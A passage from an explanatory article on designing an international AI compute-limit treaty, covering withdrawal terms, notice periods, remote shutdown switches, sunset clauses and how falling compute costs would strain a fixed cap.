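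A small country might accept those terms, but the United States would have to give up most of the world's AI computing power to leave, and it is hard to see who could force it to. The terms would also weaken the reassurance that normally makes exit clauses useful, because a government could leave only by giving up the industry it was leaving to protect. Scher and colleagues admit that deterring withdrawal is hard in practice and cite North Korea as an example.

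Some proposed technical measures would rely less on a departing state's cooperation. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several members to keep working, or members could put their main data centres in third countries that would seize them if the owner left the agreement. These measures would make withdrawal much less attractive, but each government would first have to give power over its most valuable computers to a rival.

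A 12-month notice period has a drawback too. If an outsider could build a data centre in four months, a member that gave notice of withdrawal on the first day of construction would still be bound by the agreement for eight months after the data centre opened. Scher and colleagues propose that members stop the outsider, by force if necessary. Finke's shorter notice period is for members that cannot or will not do that.

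### Planning for an end

An agreement can also end because it has achieved its purpose. Finke reviewed eight sets of arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified when success would make the whole treaty unnecessary. Finke recommends a five-year agreement for AI. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The conditions would cover loss of control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties still disagreed on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

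Waiting to write the conditions makes sense, because nobody yet knows how to show that a very capable system is safe. But Finke recognises that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend the five years preparing to race. The end of each term would also give reluctant governments an easy chance to leave, as the end of Kyoto's first targets did.

Five years is also a long time to keep one compute limit. If the computation needed for a given ability kept falling threefold a year, a training run that was legal at the end of the five years could produce a model that would take 243 times as much computation to train today. The parties would have to lower the cap repeatedly or restrict research to keep abilities where they were. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date, and members would lift the limits only once they judged that the danger had passed. That avoids the deadline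 but gives hesitant governments less reason to sign.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no state outside the agreement could realistically develop frontier AI, because members would have less need to withdraw without an outsider to keep up with. A state might still claim that circumstances had changed so fundamentally that the treaty no longer bound it, which international law allows in rare cases. Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

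While capable outsiders remain, drafters could require 12 months' notice for withdrawal and shorten it only if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to exceed the cap. They could also let members raise the cap together in that case, so that no one had to leave to keep up. Either rule would give a member that wanted to resume training a reason to exaggerate what outsiders were doing, so inspectors would need their own evidence. Members would also have to decide in advance how far to follow an outsider whose systems they considered dangerous.
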